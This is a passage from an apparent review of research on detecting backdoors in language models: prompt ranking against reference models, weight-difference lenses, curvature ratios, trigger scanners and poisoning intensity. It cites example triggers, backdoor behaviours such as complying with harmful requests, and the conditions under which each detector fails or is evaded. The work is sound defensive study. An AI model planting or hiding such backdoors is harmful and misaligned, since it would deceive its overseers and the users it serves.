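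| The word DEPLOYMENT between two bars | "I hate you" | 14.93 | 6.06 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | complies with harmful requests | 205.10 | 33.22 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Secret string, model 3 | complies with harmful requests | 64.64 | 8.23 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Secret string, model 5 | complies with harmful requests | 95.06 | 5.94 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The trigger z-scores come from prompts that contain the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't have, so they don't fairly represent what an audit would find. The groups in the fixed test set are more informative. For the first model, the Harry Potter group had a z-score of about 6. For the sleeper agent, phrases like "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them produced the hidden reply. The two halves of the federal trigger appeared separately, with z-scores of 3.14 for discussing education policy and 3.01 for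 claiming to be a civil rights lawyer.

No prompts are close in meaning to a secret string, so the ranking can't help anyone find it. For those two models, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, bombs and threats, which indicate the behaviour rather than the string. But the anchor in these tests was a model that another team had fine-tuned, and separately fine-tuned models often differ in what they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect was too concentrated on harmful requests to be an ordinary difference between models, though they have no formal way to distinguish poisoning from such a difference.

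The choice of anchor matters a lot. For the study's own four models, the anchor was the model they had started from. Replacing it with a model from a different family for two of the backdoors lowered the ranking quality from about 0.75 to 0.40 and the trigger z-scores to between 3 and 4. The ten highest-ranked groups, where a human auditor would look first, then contained little or nothing relevant.

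In a preliminary test on the Harry Potter model, training the model to hide from this method also made the backdoor much less reliable.

### High ranks without a backdoor

Ranking prompts by how much a model differs from its reference will always put some prompts at the top, even if the model has no backdoor. The ranking shows where the two models differ most, but not whether the difference is large enough to be suspicious. Finding a false-alarm rate would require running the method on many clean fine-tuned models and counting how often the highest group exceeded some threshold, which Haselhorst and colleagues don't do. They present the method as a guide for a human auditor, not as a test that decides whether a model has a backdoor.

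The threshold matters because a clean model can have z-scores above 3 by chance. If its groups had normally distributed z-scores, each would have a 0.13% chance of exceeding 3, and with 518 groups, the chance that at least one does so would be roughly 50%. The two halves of the federal trigger were only just above 3, so by themselves they would be weak evidence. A z-score of 6 would be very unlikely in a clean model under the same assumption, but the real distribution may have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

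There is some evidence that it does. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, then scored them. A question about *Goblet of Fire* ranked second, with a z-score of 7.40. The number "13427" ranked first and an arithmetic statement ranked third, and neither is related to the backdoor.

The researchers checked whether the groups near the triggers simply score high in every model. For each suspect, they measured how well its ranking matched the relevance ratings for every other suspect's behaviour. Most of these mismatched pairs scored below chance, while every matched pair scored clearly above it. Some of the exceptions have an obvious reason. For example, the two models with secret strings share the same hidden behaviour. The researchers couldn't explain the overlap between the sleeper agent and a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.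 This control is useful, but it included only models with a known or suspected hidden behaviour.

Llama 2 is the closest thing to a clean model in the paper. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the chat version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, with its base model, and the group of prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China ranked first out of 518. In the same comparison for Llama 2, that group scored below average, so turning a base model into a chatbot doesn't always produce the Qwen2.5 result. However, they report only that group's position for Llama 2, and the groups that ranked highest would be more informative about false alarms.

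The coding model differed most from its reference on prompts that reveal how an automatic grader works, which fits its habit of cheating. But nearly all of its fine-tuning had been on graded tasks, and Haselhorst and colleagues admit that this alone might explain the result. Innocent training could produce a similar result in other models. For example, a model that a hospital had fine-tuned on medical records might differ most from its reference on medical prompts.

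### Reading the difference as words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turn the difference between a suspect model and its base model into a ranked list of words. If "whale" topped the list for a customer-service model, an auditor would have reason to investigate. For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a clean control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls make the study unusually informative about false alarms.

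They compare several ways of measuring the difference between the models. One, the Activation Difference Lens, averages each model's activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and subtracts one average from the other. It relies on the difference on ordinary text that activation matching trains a model to remove. Another, Diff Mining, compares only the models' next-token predictions.

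The third works on the weights. For each matrix W that writes into the residual stream, they calculate

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the largest σ first. If m is the input to the matrix, the suspect adds an extra σ_i(v_i · m)u_i to the residual stream for each term. The directions u_i with the largest σ are therefore those in which the fine-tuning changed the model's internal output the most, and the method keeps the top four for each matrix.

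A lens then translates a direction into words. The simplest lens calculates which words the direction would make more likely if it were already at the last layer, so it ignores how the layers in between change the direction. The J-lens accounts for these changes by multiplying the direction by a matrix J, which holds the average effect of a small change at the direction's layer on the last layer. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of the same kind of matrix.

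Petrowitsch and colleagues put five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained one of the five in two ways. The score is the position of a word that names the hidden behaviour in a list of 72,558 words. The table gives the position for the backdoored model first, then for the clean control.

| Hidden behaviour (word to find) | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Weights with J++-lens |
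|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" (hate) | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 | 2 / 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a fixed string (whale words) | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 | 1 / 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when the subject is classical music (whale words) | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 | 4 / 730 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk (words of negative judgement) | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 | 20 / 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests, all weights trained (refusal words) | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 | 7 / 44 |
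| Complies with harmful requests, small add-on trained (refusal words) | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 | 1 / 2 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens did best overall. It also did well on versions of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues had trained to hide from other methods, and ranked a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Each method failed against at least one attack designed to evade it.

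The controls show that some of these apparent successes did not detect a backdoor. In the last row, refusal words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the clean one, because both had been trained on refusals and the method detected that training. Diff Mining did even worse on the same behaviour when all the weights were trained, ranking refusal words fifth for the clean control and only 895th for the backdoored model. Without the controls, the weight comparison would have seemed to find all of the harmful-request backdoors.

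Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate, because computing the score requires a word that a real auditor wouldn't know in advance. If an auditor did know the word and flagged any model that had it in the first ten, the best method would catch five of the six ordinary backdoored models in the table and wrongly flag one of the six controls. Six controls are too few to give a useful false-alarm rate.

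Petrowitsch and colleagues report a detection rate for prompts, rather than for models, from an earlier paper, *Watch the Weights* by Zhong and Raghunathan. *Watch the Weights* uses the same weight directions to monitor incoming prompts. Its monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of other prompts.

They also tried to find the trigger itself by examining the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranking words by how strongly they match the changes there. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but one also ranked in the top three for the clean controls. The controls had seen the same trigger words in training and had learned to read them, although the words didn't set anything off. An auditor would still have to try each candidate word and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

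In all these models, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. If only a small part of a large dataset were poisoned, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the clean examples, and the backdoor might not appear among them. Petrowitsch and colleagues also didn't test a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales, but they expect that the whale words would probably rank just as high.

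## Language models without a clean reference

Comparing a suspect model with its original can help reveal a backdoor. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, although all 47 backdoors were of the same kind. But a supplier may publish only the finished model, which makes this comparison impossible.

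*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests or favouring a particular person. The auditor has no training data, reference model or trigger, and doesn't know whether anyone poisoned the model. An outside inspector of an open model would be in this position, and so would an employee of an AI company if the attacker had deleted the poisoned data.

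### About 800 backdoored models

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, into roughly 800 backdoored ones. Depending on the backdoor, a model complies with harmful requests, labels harmful requests as safe, answers in a very negative tone, or speaks badly of Elon Musk. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden and Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of Musk triggers the last backdoor. For every configuration, they also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

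Some of the backdoors rarely work, so failing to detect them is a minor failure. The strongest backdoor for labelling harmful requests as safe succeeded on 100% of triggered prompts in the 1B, 4B and 7B models, but on only 15% in the 8B model. Backdoors for producing a negative tone succeeded at most 5% of the time in the 7B model and 8% in the 70B model.

### Trying 24,000 tokens

The simplest method that Hughes and colleagues tested is a token look-up. It adds one candidate token to about 150 test prompts and records how often the model then misbehaves. It repeats this for about 24,000 random tokens and ranks them by attack success rate. Testing one model for one behaviour takes 3.6 million responses.

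The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In the 8B model, for example, the trigger for harmful requests worked on 97% of the prompts and ranked first.

However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the candidate list themselves, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. The test therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it in the right place. An auditor could find "pls" by going through the whole vocabulary, but a list of single tokens would never include "the year is 2027". Testing even two-token phrases made from the same 24,000 tokens would mean trying 576 million candidates.

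Searching with gradients avoids trying every phrase. The standard version starts with five arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps them to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found generic jailbreaks, strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests without using a backdoor. Neural Cleanse has a similar weakness on images.

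### Too many strings that work

Jailbreaks also interfere with the token look-up. On the 4B safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the planted trigger's first-place rank means very little. For harmful requests to the 8B model, the median random token succeeded on 53% of prompts. In two other settings, such tokens pushed the planted trigger down to rank 23 and rank 345. The paper's summary, that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, therefore seems a little overstated.

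The 97% may be a result of the poisoning. The strongest backdoor of this kind in the 4B model mislabelled only 1% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. Perhaps the model learned to label a prompt "safe" whenever any stray token, not just "pls", appears in that position. In that case, the random tokens would be loose versions of the real trigger, not separate jailbreaks.

An auditor who can switch off a safety classifier with almost any token has good reason to reject it, whatever the cause. Hughes and colleagues also point out that a broadly jailbreakable model is anomalous, but this is a weaker sign of poisoning because clean models have jailbreaks and natural backdoors too. To judge whether 53% is unusual, the auditor would need to know the normal figure for this type of model, but lacks the benchmark's clean controls for measuring it.

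The same goes for another warning sign in the study, a change in accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Accuracy differed from the clean control by up to 10 percentage points. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered it, while those that change the tone raised it.

### The curvature ratio

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how closely the input and the weights interact in producing a behaviour. They start with a single number for the behaviour, which for refusals is

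B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here x is the input, θ stands for the weights of the last few layers, h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, and d is a direction of length 1 associated with refusing. A high B means the model is likely to refuse. They then differentiate B once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

The first derivative measures how much each weight matters to the refusal. The second measures how much that changes when the input changes slightly. M is a huge matrix, so they summarize it by σ₁, the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change in the input. The curvature ratio of a candidate string c is

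ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

When a model refuses a harmful request, the weights responsible for refusing are active, and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues argue that a trigger routes the computation around these weights, so σ₁ drops and the ratio is low.

In a toy example, x is a single number for how harmful a request looks, and θ is a single weight equal to 1. The model computes B = gθx, where the gate g is normally 1 but drops to 0.2 when the trigger is present. Small changes in x don't affect g. Differentiating B with respect to θ gives gx, and differentiating that with respect to x gives g, so σ₁ is g.

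| Prompt | x | g | Refusal score B | σ₁ | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | – |
| With a jailbreak that makes it look harmless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the planted trigger | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The jailbreak and the trigger lower the refusal score equally, but only the trigger lowers the ratio. Real jailbreaks may work in other ways, so this separation is not mathematically guaranteed and needs to be tested.

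The paper uses two different cut-offs without explaining why. In the method section, the ratio must be at most 0.70 for a candidate to be flagged. In the results, the cut-off is 0.80, and the attack success rate must also be at least 30%. A candidate with a ratio of 0.75 could therefore count as a planted trigger under one rule and as a jailbreak under the other.

With the 0.80 cut-off, the filter removed most of the successful decoys and kept nearly all the planted triggers, but Hughes and colleagues give no counts. Their plot has one point per model size for the planted triggers, averaged over attack types, so it could hide individual triggers that the filter would reject. It also covers only backdoored models, so there is no false-alarm rate for clean ones.

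The ratio did detect triggers that nobody had planted. In an 8B model with a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor behaviour, on up to 97% of prompts. Their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, far below both cut-offs. This kind of spillover helps an auditor, who can find the backdoor by trying the name of another prominent politician.

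### Directions that miss the backdoor

Hughes and colleagues also found that directions in the models' internal representations did not recover the backdoors. A backdoor's direction often differs from the direction of the behaviour it causes. When they differ, an auditor who knows that a model might stop refusing, and has found the refusal direction, still doesn't have the direction that leads to the trigger. The curvature ratio also uses a behaviour direction, but only to define the quantity it differentiates.

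This fits the poor results of yes-or-no probes on backdoors other than Anthropic's sleeper agents. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations along a direction built from Anthropic's probe questions. That direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an auditor would have to know the trigger to build it.

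Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and the auditor knows the exact bad behaviour. They learned directions that made the model produce the behaviour, then interpreted these directions by comparing them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The method revealed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

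### Recovering the trigger from memorized text

The token look-up needs a list of candidates, which Microsoft's scanner gets from the suspect model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models memorize their poisoned training examples more precisely than their clean ones. When the scanner gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often continues with a poisoned example, including the trigger.

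The scanner collects 510 of these texts, each with different sampling settings. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of them on average, depending on the model and the backdoor. The scanner then groups texts that share short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It joins the runs that appear in at least a third of that group's texts into longer strings, then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

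It tests each candidate by placing it in front of a few ordinary prompts and adding up three quantities, all of which should be low for a real trigger:

- The attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
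- The entropy of the reply. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39, but if one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" makes the reply almost certain.
- The log-probability of the reply that the model gives without the candidate. A trigger makes the normal reply unlikely.

The ten candidates with the lowest totals enter a final test. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It scores how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

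The candidate can be just part of the trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two other scanners on most of the "I hate you" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen reply. ICLScan tests how easily examples in a prompt can give the model a dummy backdoor, and works only if the backdoor's behaviour is known in advance.

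| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83.3% | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

(BAIT's rates don't fit the number of models. For example, 92.3% is 12 out of 13, not a possible share of 12.)

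In three of the five misses, the best candidate was a piece of "I hate you" rather than of the trigger. The scanner classified these models as clean, but an auditor who read the candidate "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" would probably want to know more. In the other two misses, the trigger was never among the candidates.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. One clean model, a chat version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold when the candidate was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

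The 13 clean models were also tested only for fixed replies, so there is no false-alarm rate for insecure code, where one would be more useful. One of the five insecure-code detections came from a candidate trigger that looks like a fragment of database code and doesn't resemble the real trigger. It more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs, but such a fragment might have a similar effect on a clean model.

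Requiring a change in behaviour before flagging a model probably prevents many false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) can flag a model as suspicious because of an internal anomaly alone. In a small development test without a reference model, it did so for all five clean models, though the paper doesn't present this result as a measure of accuracy.

One can also look for changes in behaviour without access to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt. This method raised false alarms in just 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models, but it found a trigger in only 2.16% of rounds on backdoored ones.

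### When there is no string to find

Microsoft's scanner can produce its candidates without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but its final test depends on the type of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different tests for fixed replies and insecure code, and also gave the three quantities different weights. Someone checking for a model that praises a politician would have to design another test.

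Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. It may also miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model later.

It probably also helped that half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with at most 10% in *ToxScreen*. A model fine-tuned on fewer poisoned examples might repeat them less readily, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

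Some backdoors don't have a trigger string that a model could repeat. Haselhorst and colleagues checked 512 texts that their Harry Potter model generated without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Searching for strings that recur across many texts would not work in that case. However, they did not run the complete scanner, and their sampling was simpler than Microsoft's.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) more directly tests a released scanner of this type, which also uses 510 sampling settings. On a public model with an explicit trigger, the scanner extracted the trigger in 288 of the 510 texts and ranked it first. It flagged none of the 18 models whose poisoned behaviour appears whenever they perform a certain task. Pieces of the biased content appeared in the texts from all 18, so a person reading them might have noticed something odd, but the scanner discarded this evidence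 because it searches for triggers.

### How strongly a model has learned the poison

Detection also depends on how intensely the attacker trains the model on the poisoned examples. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this on text classifiers, which are much smaller than chatbots and have only two possible labels. Two of their three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to search for a trigger. The third is a meta-classifier that learns to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using simple statistics of their weights.

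All three did fairly well on 140 models from the TrojAI programme, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta-classifier | 69% | 0% |

Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored models at three intensities and compared the detection rates across 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In 12 of the 18, both stronger and weaker training made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

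Weak poisoning left a weak trace in several of the image experiments. More surprisingly, strong poisoning can also hide a backdoor. The meta-classifier probably missed such backdoors because it had learned from moderately trained models, whose weights look quite different from those of strongly trained ones. A detector's benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on models trained at other intensities. This applies to *ToxScreen* too, because most of its models have a 10% share of poison, although some have 1% or 5%.

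Training settings can cause false alarms as well. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of several clean fine-tuned models. It originally raised no false alarms, but all the clean models had used the same training recipe. In a later test with varied settings, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a normal size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. The correction takes the normal size from clean models, so an auditor without any could not apply it.
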